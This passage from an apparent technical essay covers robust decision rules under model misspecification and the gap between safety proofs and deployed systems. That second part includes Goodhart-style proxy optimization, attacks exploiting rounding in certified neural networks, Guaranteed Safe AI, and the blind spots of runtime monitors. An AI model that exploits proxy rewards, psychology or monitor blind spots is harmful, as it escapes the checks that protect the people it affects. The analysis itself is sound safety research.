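The adversary's penalty now depends on how far its chosen distribution is from the nearest listed model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the listed models "structured", because a scientific theory or some other substantive argument supports them. The other distributions have no such support and serve only as a "protective belt" around the list. The criterion is easy to compute because the right-hand side uses only the listed models.

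In the two-action example, where A always pays 0.6 and B pays 1 with probability $p$, suppose the listed models are all values of $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9. The lowest value of B comes from the model with $p=0.7$, so B is worth

$$-\lambda\ln\big(0.7\,e^{-1/\lambda}+0.3\big).$$

| $\lambda$ | Worst $p$ | Penalty | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | B |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.058 | 0.644 | B |
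| 1 | 0.462 | 0.122 | 0.584 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.465 | A |

B's value is the worst $p$ plus the penalty. The choice switches at about $\lambda=1.15$. At $\lambda=1$, a person who can also randomize with a coin of known odds does better by choosing B about 44% of the time, which is worth 0.623.

The 0.644 is a score for comparing options, and B can return less than that. But because the criterion takes a minimum over all $p$, B's expected return under any $p$ is at least 0.644 minus twice the divergence of $p$ from the nearest listed model. This guarantee weakens as the divergence grows, like those of robust satisficing.

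### Why maxmin counts as neutral

Under every listed model, B's expected payoff exceeds A's by at least 0.1. A person who uses the criterion with $\lambda=1$ still chooses A, because they suspect that all the models are wrong in the same direction. A maxmin chooser never goes against a ranking that holds under every model, because if $f$ has at least as high an expected payoff as $g$ under every model in $Q$, then $f$'s lowest expected payoff is at least as high as $g$'s.

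Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues define *misspecification neutrality* as always following the listed models when they agree on which option is better, and they prove that maxmin is the only neutral rule in their family. Maxmin guards against not knowing which listed model is right, but a person who uses it acts as though one of them is. Maxmin is the limiting case in which $\lambda$ is infinite, so any departure from the listed models carries an infinite penalty.

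The penalty lets a person give unsupported possibilities some influence without treating them as equal to the supported ones. A maxmin chooser who worries that every listed model may be wrong can instead list more models, and with $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, maxmin also selects A. But this means treating $p=0.5$ the same as 0.7, although no theory or evidence supports 0.5, and values below 0.5 still have no effect on the choice.

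Abandoning neutrality makes choices depend on the stakes. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the choice counts, and the payoff is 0 if it does not. All expected payoffs halve, so A is worth 0.3 and B pays 0.5 or 0. With $\lambda=1$, B is now worth 0.322, so a person who chose A at full stakes now chooses B. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms rule out such reversals. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone in their framework whose choices never reverse in this way must be neutral.

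The example also shows that $\lambda$ is measured in units of payoff. If somebody converts the payoffs from pounds to pence, $\lambda$ must be a hundred times larger to give the same choices.

### What could justify a value of λ

Nobody has a natural sense of whether their $\lambda$ is 1 or 2. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, choose $\lambda$ by asking whether the available data could have exposed the feared error. Each $\lambda$ produces a worst-case model. Suppose a statistician has records of a certain length and picks whichever model, the original or the worst case, makes them more probable. The *detection-error probability* is how often the statistician picks wrongly, averaged over the two cases of which model is true. If it is near one half, the models cannot be told apart from the data and the fear is reasonable. If it is near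 zero, the data would almost certainly have revealed that the worst case was true if it were.

If the original model in the example is $p=0.7$ and there are records of 20 earlier uses of B, the worst case for $\lambda=1$ is $p=0.462$, and the statistician errs about 13% of the time. For $\lambda=2$, the worst case is $p=0.586$, and the error rate is about 30%. With 100 records, the error rates fall to less than 1% for $\lambda=1$ and about 12% for $\lambda=2$. A person who guards against any worst case whose error probability is at least 10% would therefore choose A with 20 records and B with 100.

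Somebody still has to choose the 10%, but it is easier to discuss than a penalty per unit of divergence. In their model of the US economy, Hansen and colleagues compared consumers who saw all the relevant variables with consumers who had to infer some of them, with the same detection-error probability in both cases. Having to infer the variables added little to the effect of model uncertainty on asset prices. Hansen and colleagues suspected that their measure, the detection-error probability, did not properly penalize the more complicated model. The method also relies on past records, so it cannot detect a change that has yet to happen.

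Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the fear change as evidence arrives. The agent in this theory averages over the listed models instead of taking the worst one, but applies a multiplier penalty to each. After $t$ observations the penalty is given by

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\ln\frac{\text{highest likelihood under any model}}{\text{highest likelihood under a listed model}},$$

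where $c$ is a constant. The worse the best listed model explains the past, the smaller $\lambda$ becomes.

One of Lanzani's examples shows why a learner needs such a fear. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. The agent can bet 1 on heads or tails at even odds, or stay out. The 40% model fits the data better, so an ordinary Bayesian learner comes to believe it and bets on tails forever, losing 0.2 per round on average. With Lanzani's rule and $c$ below 0.2, the poor fit keeps $\lambda$ low enough for the agent to stay out. It then earns 0, though betting on heads would have earned 0.2 per round on average.

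Lanzani proves that, with a suitable $c$, the rule approximately satisfies two requirements. The agent must earn at least what the safest action guarantees against every possible outcome, and must learn to act almost optimally if a listed model is nearly right. The proof assumes that the same listed model fits best whatever the agent does, which rules out many problems in which each action reveals different information. A suitable $c$ depends on the decision problem, so part of the difficulty of choosing $\lambda$ becomes the difficulty of choosing $c$.

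Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, apply these criteria to statistical estimates. They acknowledge that researchers may still find it hard to specify their own aversion to misspecification, so they also study simple rules that adapt to different degrees of concern.

### Wrong probabilities and missing outcomes

Option A is worth 0.6 at every $\lambda$, however fearful the person is. This follows from one of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' axioms, which requires the person to be indifferent between two options that pay the same with probability 1 under every listed model. A promise of 0.6 from a debtor who might default is therefore as good as 0.6 in hand if no listed model includes a default.

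Listing the default changes this. Suppose every model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, with a payoff of 0. A's value falls only to 0.599 at $\lambda=1$, but it falls to 0.566 at $\lambda=0.1$ and to 0.345 at $\lambda=0.05$, because the adversary can now inflate the small probability. Without the axiom, one could use a penalty that stays finite for events outside the models' support. But the adversary would still choose among distributions over a fixed list of states, so the modeler would still have to include the payer's default in that list.

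We should therefore distinguish an unexpected value of a quantity in the model, such as $p = 0.4$, from an event the model cannot represent, such as a default nobody thought of. Andrews and colleagues discuss a case near the border, a randomized trial in which treating some participants also affects others. The "average outcome without treatment" is then ambiguous, because it could refer to a world where nobody is treated or to one where only some people are. Andrews and colleagues assume that such a quantity keeps a definite meaning even when the model of the data is wrong.

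Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book gave expected utility its best-known axioms, was aware of this limit. In his theory, a state of the world determines the result of every action, and he thought no one could plan even a picnic using a complete list of such states. People instead reason in *small worlds*, descriptions that ignore most distinctions. Lanzani reads Savage as recommending Bayesian methods inside the small world and a check on how well it represents the large one. The check in Lanzani's theory measures how well the listed models fit recorded outcomes, so it works only for outcomes that the small world can describe.

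Economists call events missing from the description *unforeseen contingencies*, and the condition of a person who has not conceived of them *unawareness*. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that an ordinary list of states cannot represent unawareness. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all states, $K(E)$ the states in which a person knows that event $E$ has occurred, and $U(E)$ the states in which the person is unaware of $E$. They ask for three properties:

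1. People unaware of $E$ do not know that they do not know it: $U(E)\subseteq\neg K(\neg K(E))$.
2. Nobody knows of a specific event that they are unaware of it: $K(U(E))=\varnothing$.
3. People unaware of $E$ are also unaware of being unaware of it: $U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))$.

Applying property 1 to the event $U(E)$ and combining it with property 3 gives $U(E)\subseteq\neg K(\neg K(U(E)))$. By property 2, $K(U(E))$ is empty, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is $\Omega$. Therefore $U(E)\subseteq\neg K(\Omega)$, which means that a person who is unaware of even one event does not know $\Omega$. Since $\Omega$ is true in every state, it follows from every event. If people know what follows from the things they know, then a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. A theory therefore needs more than an ordinary set of states to describe a person who knows some things and has never thought of others.

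Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's 2013 theory, called reverse Bayesianism, describes how beliefs should change once a person discovers something new. The probability of new states comes from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios among the old probabilities stay the same. Suppose a courier gives an unserviced van a 90% chance of working next month and a 10% chance of being broken, then learns that vans get stolen. If the courier gives theft a probability of 2%, the other two become 88.2% and 9.8%, still nine to one. The theory does not determine the 2%, and it gives no protection before the discovery.

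### Guarantees from partial descriptions

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees usually require one of the learner's hypotheses to describe the environment exactly, and an agent smaller than its environment cannot hold such a hypothesis. Each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, the set of all environments that satisfy some stated property, and the agent evaluates a policy by its worst return over that set.

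*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a simple example. In each state, the hypothesis makes a prediction about only one recommended action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+f(s')\big]\ \ge\ c.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $f(s')$ is a number assigned to the next state, and $c$ is a constant. The hypothesis allows any distribution of rewards and next states that satisfies the inequality, and it does not restrict what happens after any other action. The real environment can be far more complicated than the hypothesis without contradicting it.

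The agent does not know at the start which partial description is true. The aim is to prove that if one of them is true, the agent's average return approaches what that description guarantees. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on regret, the total shortfall from the best guaranteed return, for problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and each action has an unknown set of possible distributions. An agent can have low regret in this sense and still earn much less than the best policy for the true environment.

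*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, built for simple one-step problems. The agent can average over some uncertainties with ordinary probabilities and take the worst case over others. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent records the value they would have contributed, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start.

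In the main test, one of two actions pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the action that pays more often also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered the worst case across the safe and risky worlds, while ordinary Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability. The table shows results for the Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected payoff.

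| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage caused by a badly wrong prior, but it did no better than a Bayesian with the right one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times higher. The trap was among its hypotheses from the start, so the experiment tests how the agent handles a known danger with the wrong probability, not an unforeseen danger.

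Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance. Aryal and colleagues limit their claims to small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. They also report that their regret bounds grow in proportion to time, so the average shortfall per step may not shrink to zero.

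Infra-Bayesian theory allows hypotheses to be partial descriptions of the environment, but at least one of them must still be true. The agent also needs a fixed set of possible observations and rewards, and the hypotheses in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* refer to a fixed set of states.

### A van that is stolen

Suppose somebody steals the courier's van. The model has states only for working and broken vans, so neither maxmin nor the misspecification criterion, at any value of $\lambda$, could have led the courier to plan for a stolen one.

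A test of fit can show that every listed model is wrong, but only after the van has gone missing. If the courier records the missing van as broken, it will still be recorded as broken a month later. Every listed model rules this out, because in each of them a broken van always works again the month after. Reverse Bayesianism describes how to revise the probabilities for the next van.

The courier could add a catch-all state, "something else", in advance, as Karni and Vierø did in a later version of their theory. Suppose it has a 1% chance of occurring each month, whatever the courier does, and ends all income. The return from always servicing falls from 70 to about 64, and the return from never servicing, with a 10% chance of breakdown, falls from about 75 to 69. Never servicing still has the higher return. The catch-all would help the courier choose between the policies only if the courier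 knew which one made the unknown event more likely or more costly, and that requires some description of the event.

Partial descriptions have the advantage that they can remain true after events nobody listed as possibilities. The claim "a courier who always services the van earns at least 7 a month" is false after a theft, so its guarantee no longer holds. But suppose a rental firm has agreed to supply a van whenever the courier's own is unavailable, for any reason, and the courier can always earn at least 2 a month after paying for it. The claim that the courier can earn at least 2 is still true after the theft. It holds for every event that leaves the rental agreement intact, and it fails if the firm goes bankrupt. The calculation assumes this claim, so the courier has to judge whether to trust it from what they know about the firm.

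## From a theorem to a claim about a deployed system

The remaining two of the four premises that connect a theorem to a working system are that the return measures what matters and that the deployed system is the one the designers analyzed. Either premise can be false even when the proof is correct.

### What the return leaves out

Designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy that usually correlates with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimizes the proxy. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

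Selection alone can produce the effect. Suppose a designer compares 100 policies. Each policy's measured return is its true worth plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a policy picked at random, the measured return is right on average. The policy with the highest measured return scores about 3.5 on average, but its true worth averages half of that. With 10,000 policies, the average overstatement grows from about 1.8 to 2.7. A worst-case search over transition kernels would not correct this, because the error is in the reward.

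In this example a wider search still finds better policies. It can find worse ones if a policy can raise the measure by doing damage, as when a courier paid per delivery leaves parcels in the rain.

Dalrymple and colleagues prefer a *safety specification* to an unlimited reward. The specification formally states which effects are acceptable. If it limits the probability of a collision, a system that stays below that limit satisfies it and gains nothing by lowering the probability further, though the specification still has to define "collision" correctly.

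Software engineers have long dealt with specifications that omit something. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers and come with computer-checked proofs. IronFleet's specification did not require that a request arriving twice take effect only once, which matters if the request is a payment. The program did discard duplicates, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch this off, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known of the omission and had not set out to prove this property.

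In Chapar, a check on an example client program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail. Fonseca and colleagues recommend breaking a program on purpose and confirming that the verifier rejects it. This can expose a missing requirement, but only if someone thinks of the right way to break the program.

### Proofs that held and systems that failed

The study found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications just described, three in the verification tools, and eleven in or around the *shim layer*, the small amount of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven could make servers crash or hang.

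Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every thousand events, but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed data. Verdi also ran out of memory when listing the entries a lagging computer had missed, if there were more than 500,000 of them. The code that made the list was generated from a verified function, but the proof did not cover memory use.

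These failures are outside the set, because the proofs did not account for duplicated messages or a shortage of memory. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could instead hide failures inside the set, by making a tool accept an incorrect program.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. Mature unverified systems had many such mistakes. Verification thus seems to have worked where the developers applied it, and IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes, but knowing where the bugs were helps direct testing. The interface code is typically a few hundred lines long, and a testing toolkit aimed at it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

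A proof may also cover only the design. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but many other programs that follow it have no proof about their own code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, argues that such programs are only as solid as their programmers' assumptions. Even a proof about the code doesn't cover the hardware it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, even though no instruction wrote to it.

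Neural networks have a numerical version of the problem. A *certified radius* is a distance within which, according to a proof, no change to an image alters the network's label. For a classifier that labels an image $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, the radius is

$$r=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The formula is exact for real numbers, but a computer rounds them. If the true radius is 1 and the computer calculates 1.0000001, the certificate also covers some images just beyond the true radius that the classifier labels differently. Rounding inside the classifier can also change the label of an image close to the decision boundary.

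*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit rounding errors. Starting from ordinary test images, the attacks find altered versions within the certified radius that the classifier mislabels. Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had independently used rounding to violate certificates, though its mislabeled images lay outside the certified radius of the original test image. These attacks show that an attacker can search for cases in which the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's. Because rounding errors are tiny, the attacks do not show that certified networks are fragile in general.

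*Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes computing the radius with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds them outwards, so the lower limit of the result is safe to report. The paper cites evidence that verifiers designed for ordinary computer numbers do not necessarily work for networks stored at lower precision. If an engineer compresses a certified network to fit on a phone, the old certificate may not apply to the compressed network.

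### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors set out an ambitious proposal for carrying proofs over to deployed systems in 2024, called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many possible effects.

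People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviors, which is an uncertainty set, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Suppose a car's world model lets a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 meters a second. Within two seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle of radius 6 meters, and a car that stays outside the circle will not hit them in that time. But on a narrow street with people on both sidewalks, the car could not move. Lowering the pedestrians' maximum speed in the model would let the car move, but the guarantee would no longer cover anyone who runs.

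The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model. It proposes including uncertainty about the model in the calculation, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Where physical theories are accurate only within some domain, the specification would require the system to stay in that domain. The paper also argues that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent can succeed by correcting its course as it goes, without a model that anybody could write down and check. Predicting that one plan will succeed is also easier than bounding all of its side effects.

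Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the opposing case that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the second point. They accept that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from the laws of physics, but they would infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

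In reply to Dickson, Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification may itself refer to probabilities. But a small probability still needs support from outside the proof. If the proof limits the chance of harm to $\delta$ when the world model is right, and the model is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}]\ \le\ \delta+\epsilon.$$

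If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\epsilon$ is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would hardly change it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds by one of the proposal's authors, presents the approach as a way to handle AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. A model of the pedestrian can at least start with a limit on speed, but the only obviously sound model of someone reading an AI's advice allows any reaction. Under that model, no advice can be verified as safe.

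### Proofs about software in 2026

The proposal has made more visible progress on software than on biology or psychology. Its authors expected AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that this task suits language models because a small proof checker rejects any false step a model invents, and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, written by the company's model Claude in a project with the firm Theorem. The starting point was *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. A fuzz test tries some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them up to a limit. The news report *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry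 Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) sets out the limits:

- The proofs concern 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library.
- They cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- Each program is a single-threaded binary compiled for a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux.
- The proven property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

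The claim does not cover a server that runs the same library on several threads, or a phone with a different kind of processor. A function that returns a wrong answer without crashing can satisfy the property. Where Claude first had to fix a bug, the proof covers only the fixed program, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, prove a richer set of properties for one library, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. These include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code, so no one needs to trust the compiler that produced it. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and the proof checker Lean accepted them. People must still trust about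 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, equal to 0.4% of the length of the proof.

A processor is relatively easy to describe in a world model because people designed it to follow written rules. Even when proofs are easier to produce, those rules and the specification of what a program should do can still be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec*, published by a company that sells verification, that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. The 2026 results are consistent with that view because they remove whole classes of attack on software but do not cover how an AI system's advice affects the person who follows it.

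### How to word a claim of robustness

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) observes that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified". The same is true of "robust". For example, the makers of the 1-kilogram cart whose policy is safe against every push of up to 2 newtons could describe it in three ways.

The sentence "The cart is robust" does not specify which disturbances the cart can handle or what counts as success. A buyer will naturally take it to cover anything the cart encounters, and no proof or finite series of tests can support that. The sentence is acceptable only as shorthand for a longer one that specifies both.

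"The cart never hits the end of its track under any push of up to 2 newtons" is a claim that someone can prove or refute. Supporting it requires a proof, or a sound bound, that covers every sequence of permitted pushes, and evidence that the installed controller and the real cart match the ones in the proof. A failed search for a damaging push is weaker support, as the Go programs showed. The claim can be true but of little use, so a buyer also needs measurements of the pushes where the cart will work, to support the separate claim that the set contains the real conditions.

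The third wording adds tests: "In 300 trials with an extra load drawn evenly between 0.25 and 0.5 kilograms, and no pushes, the cart never hit the end." The guarantee about pushes cannot cover these loads. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 independent trials would all succeed only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. This inference holds for loads drawn in the same way. The cart might still fail every time with a particular load, and it has not been tested with an extra load and a push together. The makers should also report the kinds of test that the cart failed, since otherwise they could run twenty kinds and mention only the three that went well.

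Showing that a failure rate is small takes a great deal of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver's intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would still drive a million miles without an intervention 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention, all in the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

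### Monitoring and fallback

Conditions can move outside the modeled uncertainty set after deployment, and a system can monitor for this. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, *runtime monitors* check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has a smaller specification, such as stopping without hitting anything, and its own world model with weaker assumptions. There may be several levels of backup.

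A minimax guarantee holds only within the modeled uncertainty set, and monitoring checks whether the deployed system is still within that set. A critic who favors monitoring objected in another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that anyone who trusted the guarantee would have no reason to monitor. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

The monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, and a one-second reaction delay adds another 20. If the fallback is braking, it must take over before fog reduces visibility to 60 meters, because after that the car may be unable to stop for something that has just come into view. The fallback has an uncertainty set too. On ice that limits braking to 1 meter per second squared, the same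 car needs 220 meters, including the delay.

A monitor that measures only visibility does not detect the ice. More generally, suppose that conditions $u$ inside the set and $u'$ outside it produce the same measurements with the same probabilities. Any rule based on those measurements then raises the alarm equally often in both, so a rule that rarely gives false alarms in $u$ will rarely detect $u'$. To detect the ice, the car needs another measurement, such as wheel slip, and somebody must have thought of ice to include it. An alarm for unusual readings requires less foresight, but it too responds only to what the sensors record.

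Even with the right measurement, detection can be slow. Suppose the courier skips services because the set caps the monthly probability of a breakdown at 0.12, and plans to start servicing the van if it breaks down three or more times in ten working months. If the true probability has risen to 0.3, this rule misses the change 38% of the time. If it is still 0.12, the rule raises a false alarm 11% of the time. Waiting for more data would reduce both errors, but the courier would be paying for breakdowns in the meantime.

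Designers sometimes multiply the probabilities of separate failures. If conditions leave the set on one trip in a hundred and the monitor misses one departure in a hundred, the car goes unprotected on one trip in 10,000. That figure holds only if the monitor is as reliable during departures as it was in tests. Fog that blinds the driving system's camera will also blind a monitor that relies on the same camera, and the car could then go unprotected on nearly every foggy trip.
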